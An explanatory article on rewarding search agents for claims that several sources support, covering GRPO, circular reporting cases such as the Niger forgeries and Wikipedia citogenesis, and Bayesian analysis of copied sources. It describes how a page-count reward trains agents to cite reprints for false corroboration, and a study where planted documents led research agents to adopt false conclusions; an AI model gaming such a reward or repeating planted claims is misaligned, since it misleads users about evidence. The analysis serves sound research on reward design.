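# Rewarding claims that several sources support, when the sources may be copies

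## What is a corroboration reward?

A corroboration reward is a training score that rises with the number of sources supporting a claim. Developers can use it to train a search agent, which is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer with citations. The idea comes from journalism, where reporters may hold back a claim until a second source confirms it. This check works when the second source got its information independently. On the web, the second source may be a copy of the first, and counting pages doesn't distinguish copies from independent sources.

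### How a search agent learns from scores

A search agent works in rounds. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model writes down a thought, calls a tool and receives the result in each round. One tool lists web pages for a query, another opens a page, and a third finds a keyword in the open page. Eventually the model stops searching and writes an answer that cites the pages it used.

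Developers improve such a model by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an adjustment to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. The model answers the question a number of times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and each answer receives a score. The program then works out an "advantage" for each one:

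advantage = (score of this answer − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The adjustment raises the probability of the words the model produced in that attempt if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. It excludes the text of the web pages because the model did not write it. For example, *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters in 140 rounds, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of 71,680 scored answers.

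In this basic form, the score is given to the whole attempt, without identifying which habit earned it. Any habit that tends to accompany high scores therefore becomes more common, including ones the developers didn't intend. As a result, a small flaw in how the score is defined can produce a regular habit.

### Three kinds of score

The simplest score compares the final answer with an answer key. *SOAR* (2026), which describes a training method for search agents, defines it as 1 if the answer matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise. This score suits questions with a short answer, such as a name or a year. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for the final answer alone with rewards that also grade the intermediate steps. Across three base models, the simplest answer-only reward did as well or better in most settings.

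However, it does not score the evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can get the full score after checking only some of the conditions in the question, or by making up a name that happens to be correct. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with four answers that all give the year 1945 and receive a score of 1. One rests on two independent sources. Another has three citations that trace back to a single origin, a third ignores contrary evidence, and the last cites contrary evidence as if it supported the answer.

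A citation-support reward is a training score based on whether the cited pages support an answer's claims. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training an open search agent, describes the steps. A program splits the answer into claims and joins the passages cited for each one. A judge, which is a language model used to accept, reject or score claims, then rates the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). A claim with no citation gets 0 if the judge classifies it as needing one.

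The number of pages doesn't affect that rating, since the judge reads the passages as one text. A variant in *Dr.Credit* (2026) also checks the sources one by one. For each claim, it takes the harmonic mean of the support from all the cited sources together and the fraction of those sources that support the claim individually. One supporting page scores 1 on both measures, and so do five, so an agent has no reason to look for a second page once it has a good one.

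A corroboration reward supplies that reason. Let n be the number of cited pages that support a claim. A simple version is:

reward = min(n, 3) / 3

One page earns a third, two pages earn two thirds, and three or more earn the full score of 1. The cap stops the agent from raising its score by citing more than three pages. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues take at most 20 cited web addresses from an answer.

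The formula is a simplified model, and published rewards combine page counts with other terms. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu and colleagues) includes the term min(m/6, 1), where m is the number of distinct valid citations in the answer. With the paper's weights, this term contributes at most 0.016 (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2) to a total reward of 1. Because m covers the whole answer, six citations for six different claims earn as much as six for one claim. The term therefore encourages citing many sources, which is weaker than corroboration. *EG-GRPO* (2026), by contrast, credits each required fact only once, at the earliest citation that supports it, so finding the same fact again earns nothing.

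### Why developers might want it

There is little need to count sources when an answer key exists, so the case for counting them applies to long research answers, which have no key. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) contrasts these answers with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, similarly says that methods for training agents on short questions with checkable answers do not carry over directly to open-ended research.

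The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies to the answer. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained partly on tasks with known answers and partly on open-ended tasks with rubrics, with a language model as the grader. But a rubric covers only the points its writers foresaw. For any other claim in a long answer, the grader may have little besides the cited pages to check it against.

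Those pages can be wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that argued for false conclusions and inserted them into the search results of research agents. None of the agents' final texts adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did with one, across six combinations of agent software and language model. Because the documents were planted and imitated papers from authoritative institutions, the figure does not estimate how often agents adopt false conclusions from the ordinary web. It does show the limit of a citation-support reward, which gives full credit to an agent that faithfully quotes a false page.

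Faithful citing and good choice of source also turn out to be separate skills. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten language models with web search. In 30.6% of them the answer distorted the page, and 27.1% pointed to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source in only 8.0% of its citations but misreported the page in 42.3%. (An unsuitable type of source is of course not the same as a false one.)

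Corroboration could stand in for the missing answer key, and a program can count it. A page can be wrong for many reasons, so two people who investigated separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), on checking claims with language models, provides some evidence for this approach. It found that combining evidence from several sources improved the results, and that models were more confident when sources such as PubMed, Google and Wikipedia agreed. But models can be more confident without being more accurate, and a Google result and a Wikipedia article may well draw on the same original source.

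Developers already ask for corroboration in other ways. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that cross-checks evidence from several sources before drafting. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu and colleagues told agents to treat information as unverified until corroborated, and to rest important claims on primary sources or independent evidence. In one agent system, this instruction reduced the share of texts adopting the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the language model, to 37–57%.

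### Five pages and one reporter

Suppose a river floods a town. A reporter for the regional newspaper counts the damaged houses and publishes the figure 340. Four news sites reprint her article, two of them word for word, one in shortened form and one reworded. A search agent then writes an answer about the flood and cites all five pages for the figure.

Each page supports the claim, so n = 5 and the reward is min(5, 3)/3 = 1. The claim earns the full score even though all five pages rely on one walk through the town. If the agent had cited only the newspaper, the claim would have earned 1/3. The answer might also say that the hospital closed for two days and cite two pages, the hospital's own log and an article by a journalist who stood at the locked door. This claim would earn 2/3, less than the reprinted figure, even though two people observed the closure separately.

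During training, this difference in scores changes the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a question about the number of damaged houses. Three cite only the newspaper, and the fourth also cites the reprints. The scores are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. Their mean is 1/2 and their sample standard deviation is 1/3, so the first three attempts each get an advantage of −0.5 and the fourth gets +1.5. Training then makes the fourth attempt more likely, although it contains no more information about the flood than the others. The scores and advantages would be the same if the reporter had counted one street twice and the true figure were 290.

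Four terms help to describe what went wrong:

- A **report** is one page or article that states a claim. The flood figure has five reports.
- A **copy** is a report that takes its claim from an earlier report, whether word for word, edited or reworded. Four of the five reports are copies.
- An **evidence root** is the act of observation, measurement or first-hand reporting from which a report's support for a claim finally comes. All five reports have the same root, the reporter's count.
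- **Independent sources** are sources whose support for a claim comes from different evidence roots. The flood figure has no two independent sources.

Several cited reports that trace back to the same original source are false corroboration. The flood figure is a single-source claim, and it would still be one if fifty sites repeated it.

Zhao and colleagues, who trained a reward model to check independence, instructed a judge to trace each cited source's support for the claim to its origin, or evidence root, and to group the sources by root. Reprints of one press release share a root, as do several channels of the same organisation or several queries to the same dataset. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets are different roots, even when they concern the same event. A page that only mentions that "multiple outlets" have reported something adds no root.

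A page can have different evidence roots for different claims. Suppose the mayor announces at a press conference that the flood damaged 340 houses, and two journalists in the room write it down. The claim that the mayor gave this figure has two evidence roots, because two people heard her, but the claim that the flood damaged 340 houses has only one, which is whatever count the mayor's office made.

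### Similar text, derivation, separate gathering and truth

Pages can look alike without one having copied the other, and a claim can be false even if several people checked it separately. The table pairs the newspaper's article, as the first report, with a second report that gives the same figure.

| Second report | Similar text? | Derived from the first? | Separate gathering? | Figure true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
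| A word-for-word reprint; the reporter counted correctly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A reworded version; the reporter counted a street twice | No | Yes | No | No |
| An insurer inspects the houses and reaches the same, correct figure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another reporter walks the streets and, like the first, mistakes sheds for houses | No | No | Yes | No |

Similar text suggests copying but does not prove it. Two sites may print the same statement from the fire brigade without either having seen the other's page, and they still share one evidence root. A site that derives from another source may also gather evidence of its own. For example, it may start from the newspaper's article and then send someone to count again, which adds a root under the test of Zhao and colleagues.

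The last row of the table matters most for training. Even claims gathered separately can be false, because people can share a mistaken method. Zhao and colleagues therefore present their measure as one of how well sources support an answer, and leave factual correctness to other checks. A true claim may also have only one root, because only one person saw the event. Under the formula, such a claim earns a third of the full score when the agent cites it honestly, and the full score when the agent finds two reprints.

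In the formula, n counts pages and doesn't directly measure any of these four properties. The designers use this count in the hope that claims supported by more pages are more often true. Does rewarding claims that several sources support make answers more truthful?

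## How does one source come to look like many?

A reader who compared the five pages in the flood example would soon notice the reprints. Real copies are often harder to spot because each one appears under a different name and sometimes in different words. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. An editor who reprints a story and an analyst who passes on a report may both believe it, and each adds one more apparent source.

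Circular reporting happens when other sources seem to confirm a claim but in fact took it from the first source. One well-documented case comes from the intelligence services, whose staff compare sources as part of their job.

### The Niger uranium forgeries

In 2001 and 2002 Rocco Martino, an Italian former spy, was trying to sell forged papers to Western intelligence services. The papers described an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a lightly refined uranium ore. The Los Angeles Times, in *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*, reviewed the seemingly independent reports that reached Washington in those years and concluded that they were based on information from his papers.

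By former officials' accounts, the CIA rejected Martino's story when it came from him directly, then accepted it from a friendly government. A former CIA official said in the Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* (2005) that the United States was offered the same documents in 2001 and quickly rejected them as forgeries. In October 2001, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA a report that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Journalists widely identified the service as Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. A former official said in a press account quoted by the blog Emptywheel that the CIA circulated the report because it did not know the Italians relied on Martino too.

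At first, in a brief of 18 October, the CIA's analysts wrote that no other source corroborated the agreement. In February 2002 the same foreign service sent a second report, with what it presented as the verbatim text of the deal. The extra detail impressed analysts at the CIA and at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A week later the DIA issued a report headed "Niamey signed an agreement to sell 500 tons of uranium a year to Baghdad". Its analysts took the content from the CIA's report without assessing its credibility. Policymakers now had reports from two agencies, both based on the same set of papers.

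The text also matched 1999 intelligence that the analysts already had, which showed that an Algerian businessman was arranging a trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. This intelligence had its own evidence root, but it supported only the claim that the ambassador planned to visit, not the claim of a sale. A forger who knew of the visit could have built the story around it.

Vice President Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a retired diplomat, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. It asked him to check a sale of 500 tons, apparently the same transaction as in the forged agreement. Wilson and the US ambassador both concluded that such a sale was highly unlikely. But Wilson also reported that a former prime minister remembered an Iraqi delegation wanting to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in June 1999. The former prime minister had taken this to mean uranium.

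*Niger Conclusions* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, found that the account of Wilson's trip made the original CIA reports more credible to most analysts, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their own doubts. Wilson accepted the point about the delegation but told the Los Angeles Times, for *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, that his findings did not support the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium. The forged agreement had prompted an inquiry, which many analysts then treated as support for the agreement.

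Asking people to confirm a story can also teach it to them. While researching his novel *Roots*, Alex Haley told Gambian experts the family story of his ancestor Kunta Kinte. They looked for an oral historian who might know it, and found a man who told Haley much the same story. Critics later concluded that the man was retelling what Haley had told the experts.

In the Niger case, the French service noticed the connection because it had seen the papers. Martino had offered them to the French for $100,000 earlier in 2002, and French technicians had judged them fake. Alain Chouet, who ran the French unit on weapons proliferation, recalled that when the CIA sent precise questions that summer, they seemed to follow the papers almost word for word. The team he sent to Niger found no sale, and he says his service told the CIA so in formal cables. A US official called this account "at odds with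 our understanding", and the former CIA official could confirm its general conclusions but not the details of the exchange.

The story kept arriving in Washington through new channels.

| When | What arrived | Who passed it on | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 to March 2002 | Three reports of a uranium agreement | A foreign service, widely reported to be Italy's | The forged papers |
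| February 2002 | A DIA report on the agreement | The Pentagon | The CIA's second report |
| March 2002 | An account of Wilson's trip | The CIA | Interviews in Niger about the alleged deal |
| September 2002 | A public statement that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa | The British government | Disputed |
| October 2002 | Copies of the papers themselves | An Italian journalist, through the US embassy in Rome | The forged papers |
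| November 2002 | A tip about 20 barrels of yellowcake in a warehouse in Benin | A US Navy investigator | A telephone call from a West African businessman |

The October delivery began when Martino offered the papers to Elisabetta Burba, a reporter for the magazine *Panorama*, for about $18,000. Her editor told her to ask the American authorities whether the papers were authentic, so she took them to the embassy. The State Department passed copies to the CIA and to nuclear experts at three other agencies. The November tip may have had a separate origin. A US defence attaché visited the warehouse in December and saw what looked like only bales of cotton, yet the DIA kept citing the tip until June 2003.

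A US intelligence official later described the mistake to the Los Angeles Times: "People didn’t realize it was the same bad information coming in different doors." The mistake was hard to notice because intelligence services routinely remove details about a source before they share a report, to protect their informants. An analyst who receives two such reports may be unable to tell that both came from the same person.

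In February 2003 US officials gave the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and told it that two streams of reporting pointed to an Iraqi attempt to get uranium from Niger. Within days Jacques Baute, who led the agency's work on Iraq, checked one of the references on Google and found that a letter dated 2000 cited Niger's 1965 constitution, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. His staff found many more errors, and on 7 March the agency's director told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The CIA recalled its three original reports in April, after the invasion of Iraq had begun.

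It remains unclear whether every government relied on the forgeries. British officials say that they had more than one source and did not see the papers until March 2003, and a British parliamentary inquiry found their analysis credible. But Martino told an Italian newspaper that Italy's service had sent the dossier to Britain. Italian authorities deny any role in forging or spreading it. Britain refused to show its evidence to the atomic energy agency, saying it belonged to another government. Accounts of France's suspicions also conflict. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, traced them to the same documents, but Chouet says his service rejected the documents. Without the underlying reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the British claim had an independent source. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

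A second claim about Iraq shows how many reports one person can produce. An Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, said he knew of mobile factories for biological weapons. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him. Analysts also thought three other informants confirmed his account. One later took his statement back, and the DIA had already warned that another was a fabricator. But it had failed to recall that man's report, so analysts began to use it again.

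### Citogenesis

Citogenesis, a word Randall Munroe introduced in his web comic *xkcd* in November 2011, is circular reporting through Wikipedia. Someone adds a statement to a Wikipedia article without giving a source. A journalist looks up the subject and repeats the statement, usually without mentioning Wikipedia. An editor finds the journalist's article and cites it in Wikipedia as the source. Wikipedia's editors look for a reliable publication that states the claim, and the journalist's article meets that test even though the claim came from Wikipedia.

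In July 2008 a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the Brazilian aardvark. He assumed somebody would notice the missing citation and flag the sentence for removal, according to the Wikipedia article *Brazilian aardvark*. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites. No use of it online predates his edit.

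The nickname then appeared in the British press. On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Metro* all used it in articles about exotic animals living wild in Britain. Two of the articles said about ten of the animals lived in Cumbria. The shared date and figure suggest that the papers worked from the same study or press release, in which case the nickname may have reached all four through a single document. The nickname later appeared in a book from the University of Chicago and a scholarly work from the University of Cambridge.

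*The New Yorker* told the story of the edit in May 2014. The next day, on Wikipedia's discussion page, an editor asked others not to restore the nickname unless they had a source from before 2008. This is a good test, because a source published before the edit cannot have copied the nickname from it. Another contributor objected that the editor was using one press article to prove another wrong, and that people on the internet now really did call coatis by this name.

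The objection is partly right, because a nickname becomes real once enough people use it. By 2014 many people had separately written "Brazilian aardvark", so there was plenty of evidence that some people used the name, but still none that it had existed before the edit.

In the BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022), two friends describe how a false claim about the toaster's inventor began. On 6 February 2012, a university lecturer warned his students not to rely on Wikipedia and mentioned that a friend of his had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex then replaced that name with that of the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, and wrote that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. Alex later said, "We had no idea who invented the toaster".

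The *Daily Mirror* soon listed MacMasters' toaster among Britain's great inventions. In February 2013 Alex created a Wikipedia article about the inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. He kept adding details, such as a role in lighting the London Underground. News outlets and other publications repeated the claims, and Alex then cited those publications in the article. By this stage a reader who checked the references would have found real publications that stated what the article attributed to them.

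More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2018 the Bank of England listed him with 988 other eligible candidates for the £50 note, then dropped him after further checks. The hoax lasted more than ten years, until July 2022, when a 15-year-old schoolboy thought the photograph looked edited and posted his suspicion online. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within 24 hours. The boy examined the evidence directly, as Baute did with the Niger letter, while others had relied on the list of references.

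In some cases people did have the right answer and still could not correct the article. In 2009 someone entered 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated this year in 2011. People who asked primary sources were told several times that the year was 1989. But Wikipedia's editors usually treat the BBC as reliable, so the wrong year was difficult to remove. They restored the right one only after a US television station had covered the dispute in 2019, which gave them a publication to cite. (A name can spread in the same way: in 2009 German and foreign newspapers printed an extra forename, Wilhelm, that someone had added to the Wikipedia article on the politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg.)

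### The ordinary routes

People remember these cases because the claims were false. Most copying is routine business, and much of what it spreads is true.

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their stories to client newspapers, which may print them in full, shorten them or add a locally written opening. A company that owns several newspapers can publish one article in all of them. Outlets also license material from other publishers, such as columns or a public-radio network's reports. Organisations send the same press release to many newsrooms. Aggregators republish articles from other outlets, and scraping programs copy whole pages.

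Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much each route contributes. They found near-copies at different outlets using a program that detects shared runs of words, then labelled 150 of the pairs. The last column of the table below adds signs that a reader might look for.

| Route | Pairs out of 150 | Possible visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agency copy | 52 | The agency's name in the credit or at the start of the text |
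| Same owner | 40 | The same publisher's name on both sites |
| Licensed syndication | 22 | A credit to the network or columnist |
| Press release | 8 | Identical quotations; the release on the organisation's own site |
| Aggregator | 1 | A link to the original, or a later date |
| Detector error | 27 | None, since neither page copied the other's story |

In the 27 errors, the program had matched standard text, such as login pages and paywall notices, or reports written from the same template. The other 123 pairs were real cases of dependence. Agency copy was the largest group, with 52 pairs, but syndication and sharing between titles with the same owner together accounted for 62. A reader who knows only that newspapers reprint agency stories could therefore still mistake about half of the 123 pairs for separate reporting.

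The categories overlap, because papers with the same owner may all carry the same agency story, but each pair received only one label. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the authors then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, drawing from a larger set that included pairs the program had not matched. They chose the same label for 84 pairs, and agreed on all 100 about whether one source lay behind both articles. The total number of dependent pairs is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by route.

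We can infer little about scraping on the wider web from the single aggregator pair. The articles came from CC-News, a collection of pages from news outlets, whereas the hundreds of sites that repeated the Brazilian aardvark hoax were mostly not newspapers. Some websites copy Wikipedia wholesale, and one of them carries the article about the hoax.

### How common is copying?

Metales and colleagues drew a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. A program linked 37,705 of them, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. This share changed little with the similarity threshold, rising to 19.9% with a looser one and falling to 17.4% with a stricter one.

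The linked articles formed 12,243 chains, or groups of near-copies. Most chains (7,550) covered two outlets, but 4,693 covered three or more, including 165 that covered between 11 and 50. So 38% of the chains contain enough pages to give a claim the full score in the flood example.

The true share of copied articles is probably higher than 18.9%, for several reasons. The sample contains about 28% of the whole collection, so an article's copies are often missing from it. Suppose an article has k copies in the collection. The chance that at least one of them is also in the sample is roughly

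1 − 0.72^k

This gives 28% for an article with one copy, 63% for three copies and 96% for ten. The count therefore misses many short chains but few long ones. It also leaves out copies at outlets outside the collection.

By contrast, the detector's false matches, 27 among 150, would make copying look more common than it is. Metales and colleagues tested this by deleting every line found in at least 20 articles and rerunning the program. Of the labelled pairs it still found, 97% were real, and the share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%.

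A larger gap comes from articles that share a source but not their wording. In a separate test, Metales and colleagues collected 250 pairs of articles with similar headlines but few phrases in common, published by different outlets at most a day apart. Two of the researchers labelled each pair without seeing the other's labels. They agreed that 100 pairs reported the same event independently and that 63 came from the same source, such as a wire story or press release that a journalist had rewritten. Of these 163 pairs, 39% had a common source that a search for near-copies would have missed. The researchers chose the pairs for their similar headlines, so this figure does not apply to news in general and cannot simply be added to the 18.9%.

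Lewis and colleagues similarly found in 2008 that most articles in British national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material, as Metales and colleagues recount. The journalist Nick Davies called the practice "churnalism" that same year. This reliance is broader than near-copying because it includes articles that reporters write in their own words but whose facts all come from a press release. This may be why press releases make up only 8 of the 150 labelled pairs.

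### Which copies leave a trace?

An agency credit is the most useful trace because it names the origin, but client newspapers may remove it, along with the first line and the end of the story. Metales and colleagues made 200 reprints with these edits, and their program still linked 92% of them to the originals from the remaining text.

When a journalist rewrites a story, the wording no longer shows where it came from, and the credit is often missing too. In an earlier comparison of differently worded articles, Metales and colleagues found that 9 of 167 pairs (5%) carried the same agency or press-release credit. They then read 40 of the pairs and judged that 7 had the same source. If those 40 were typical, about 29 of the 167 pairs shared a source, around three times the number that shared a credit. Forty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but a program that reads only the credits would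 miss many shared sources.

Writers who draw on Wikipedia seldom name it, so their articles often show no trace of it. A reader can instead compare dates, as the editor of the coati article did. Wikipedia keeps a dated history of every edit, which shows when a statement first appeared there. But other web pages often show no date or change without notice. For intelligence reports, even the identity of the original source may be secret.

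Language models make it much cheaper to remove the traces of copying. Metales and colleagues asked three models to rewrite 200 articles each, as a different newspaper would report the same story, while keeping every fact, name and number. Their program for detecting near-copies linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals. Anyone with access to such a model can thus turn one article into several that look like separate reports, without having to pay a reporter or delete a credit.

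A research agent can also add to the copies. When an agent finds a page arguing for a false conclusion, it will often adopt that conclusion in its own text, as Zhu and colleagues showed with planted documents. If a user then publishes that text, a later search may return both pages, and the second will look like confirmation of the first, as in citogenesis but without Wikipedia. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Metales and colleagues tracked what happened when such texts were put back on the web, so their experiments show that each step is possible but not how often the whole loop occurs.

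## How much is agreement worth when some sources are copies?

A copied claim may still be true. Whether another source's agreement should raise our confidence in the claim depends on how likely the source would be to agree if the claim were true, and how likely it would be to agree if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, combines these two probabilities.

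### Multiplying the odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 (0.80/0.20). To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one: 4/5 = 0.80. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

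The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take a yes-or-no claim, such as that a hospital closed, and start with even odds, or 1. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A source then reports a closure with probability 0.8 if the hospital closed and 0.2 if it stayed open, so the likelihood ratio for one report of closure is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

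When sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. One source gives odds of 4 and a probability of 0.80, two give odds of 16 and a probability of 0.94, and three give odds of 64 and a probability of 0.985. (A single source that is right 99% of the time gives odds of 99, more than all three together.) The third source adds much less probability than the first, but it multiplies the odds by the same factor. The simple reward min(n, 3)/3, which adds a third for each source up to three, is therefore defensible as long as the sources are independent.

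A pure copy always repeats the first report, so it agrees with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, and its likelihood ratio is 1. Adding two pure copies to one source leaves the odds at 4 to 1 and the probability at 0.80, but raises the reward from one third to the full score.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out this argument for a layperson who has to choose between disagreeing experts and wonders whether to side with the larger camp. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H. Their joint likelihood ratio splits into two parts:

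[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The first part is what X contributes alone, and the second is what Y adds once we know X's view. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For any follower, the top and bottom of the second part both equal 1, so the follower adds nothing.

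A follower who adopts only 80% of the guru's beliefs, or 40%, still adds nothing if he is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. Goldman calls him a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who rolls a die before each exam question and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If the neighbour is good at the subject, the student's answers are right more often than not, and nobody can predict them with certainty. But someone who has already seen the neighbour's paper can learn only which rolls were sixes from the student's, and that is no further evidence about the right answers.

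A small minority can therefore outweigh a large majority. If one source and nine pure copies report that the hospital closed, and two independent sources report that it stayed open, the odds that it closed are 4/16, a probability of 0.20. Goldman similarly concludes that a layperson should not side with creationists over evolutionary biologists, even if the creationists were more numerous, because reliability and independence count for more than numbers.

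### When a source might be a copy

Readers often don't know whether a page is a copy. Let c be the probability that a later source copies the first, and a the accuracy of a source that investigates for itself. A copy agrees for certain. A separate source agrees with probability a if the claim is true and 1 − a if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the later source's agreement is then:

(c + (1 − c)a) / (c + (1 − c)(1 − a))

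With c = 0.5 and a = 0.8, this is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Three agreeing sources then give odds of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, or a probability of 0.90. The table shows other values of c, with a kept at 0.8.

| Chance that each later source copies the first | Likelihood ratio of each later source | Probability after three agreeing sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
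| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.9. Independent sources seldom agree on a false claim, so a little copying makes such agreement much more common. In the example, the chance of agreeing on a true claim rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, while the chance of agreeing on a false one rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

The value of c has to be the chance of copying before we know what the later source reported. Barnett likewise assesses dependence "in advance" of learning the second opinion. Among pages that already agree, copies are more common, because a copy always agrees and a separate source sometimes doesn't. With c = 0.5, copies make up about 60% of the later sources that agree with the first. (Researchers can sometimes estimate c from the sources' conflicting answers on many other questions.)

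The table's figures also hold only if each later source copies or investigates regardless of what the others do. But ten newspapers may all have printed the same agency story. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every later source is a copy, and a 50% chance that they all investigated separately. Three agreeing sources now give a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.90. Ten give only 0.82, which is less than three do. If ten sources had each investigated, with a one-in-five chance of error, at least one would probably have disagreed, so their unanimity suggests that they all copied.

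### An editor who picks true stories

So far, the chance that a story was copied has not depended on whether it was true. Now suppose that an editor reprints the newspaper's true stories with probability 0.6 and its false ones with probability 0.3. Her reprint has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2, so it doubles the odds that the story is true. If those odds are 4 from the newspaper's story alone, her reprint raises them to 8 (a probability of 0.89), and a second such editor's reprint raises them to 16 (0.94). Together, the two reprints multiply the odds by 4, as one independent source with an accuracy of 80% would.

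Even if the editor has never visited the town, she might know which reporters make mistakes, or notice that a figure is too large for a street of that length. Her decision is then evidence, though the claim still has a single evidence root. Goldman allows for this. He says Y's agreement with X can count if Y reaches the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or if Y starts from X's reasons and tests them against objections X had not considered.

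In Barnett's exam example, a student copies his neighbour's answer, checks it, and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. He agrees with every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. The editor's reprinting has the same ratio, so it is equally strong evidence, even though she reprints far less often than he agrees.

The doubling depends on the editors judging separately. One editor may choose the stories for every newspaper a company owns, and then all their reprints reflect one decision. Under some agency contracts, a website may publish each story automatically, without anyone judging it.

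An editor who reads the story and leaves it out also provides evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Suppose ten editors read the story and three reprint it. The three reprints multiply the odds by 8, but the seven refusals multiply them by 0.02, and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.39. Three out of ten is the proportion we would expect for a false story. A search agent finds the three reprints but cannot see the seven refusals, so an agent that counts only published pages can be misled even when the editors are good.

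### Goldman and Coady

The philosopher David Coady disputes Goldman's conclusion in *When experts disagree* (2007). He rejects the principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, and offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of people. His main objection, as Alves and Posselt recount in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, is that Goldman holds the probabilities fixed when they should change with what we learn. If several sensible people trust a weather forecaster because her past forecasts were good, their trust is evidence about her reliability. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

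Suppose a newspaper is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right 50% of the time. A story it prints then has a 0.70 probability of being true. An editor familiar with the newspaper reprints 80% of its stories if it is careful and 40% if it is careless. She doesn't read them closely and can't tell the true ones from the false ones. But her reprint makes it more likely that the newspaper is careful, which raises the probability that the story is true to 0.77. A second such reprint raises it to 0.82.

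The probability never passes 0.90, however many editors reprint the story in this way, because the most we can learn from the reprints is that the newspaper is careful. If we already knew that, the probability would be 0.90 with or without them. So deference can be evidence, as Coady argues, but it adds nothing once we know everything the followers know about the source, as Goldman argues.

Barnett reaches much the same result with a student who copies his neighbour's answer only after deciding that she is reliable. An onlooker who doesn't know what the student decided can learn it from the matching answers, but the copied answer adds nothing for someone who already knows that he considers her reliable. On the web, a careful newspaper's decision to pick up a story from an unknown blog may therefore be informative, whereas one more reprint of a story from a well-known agency is worth very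 little.

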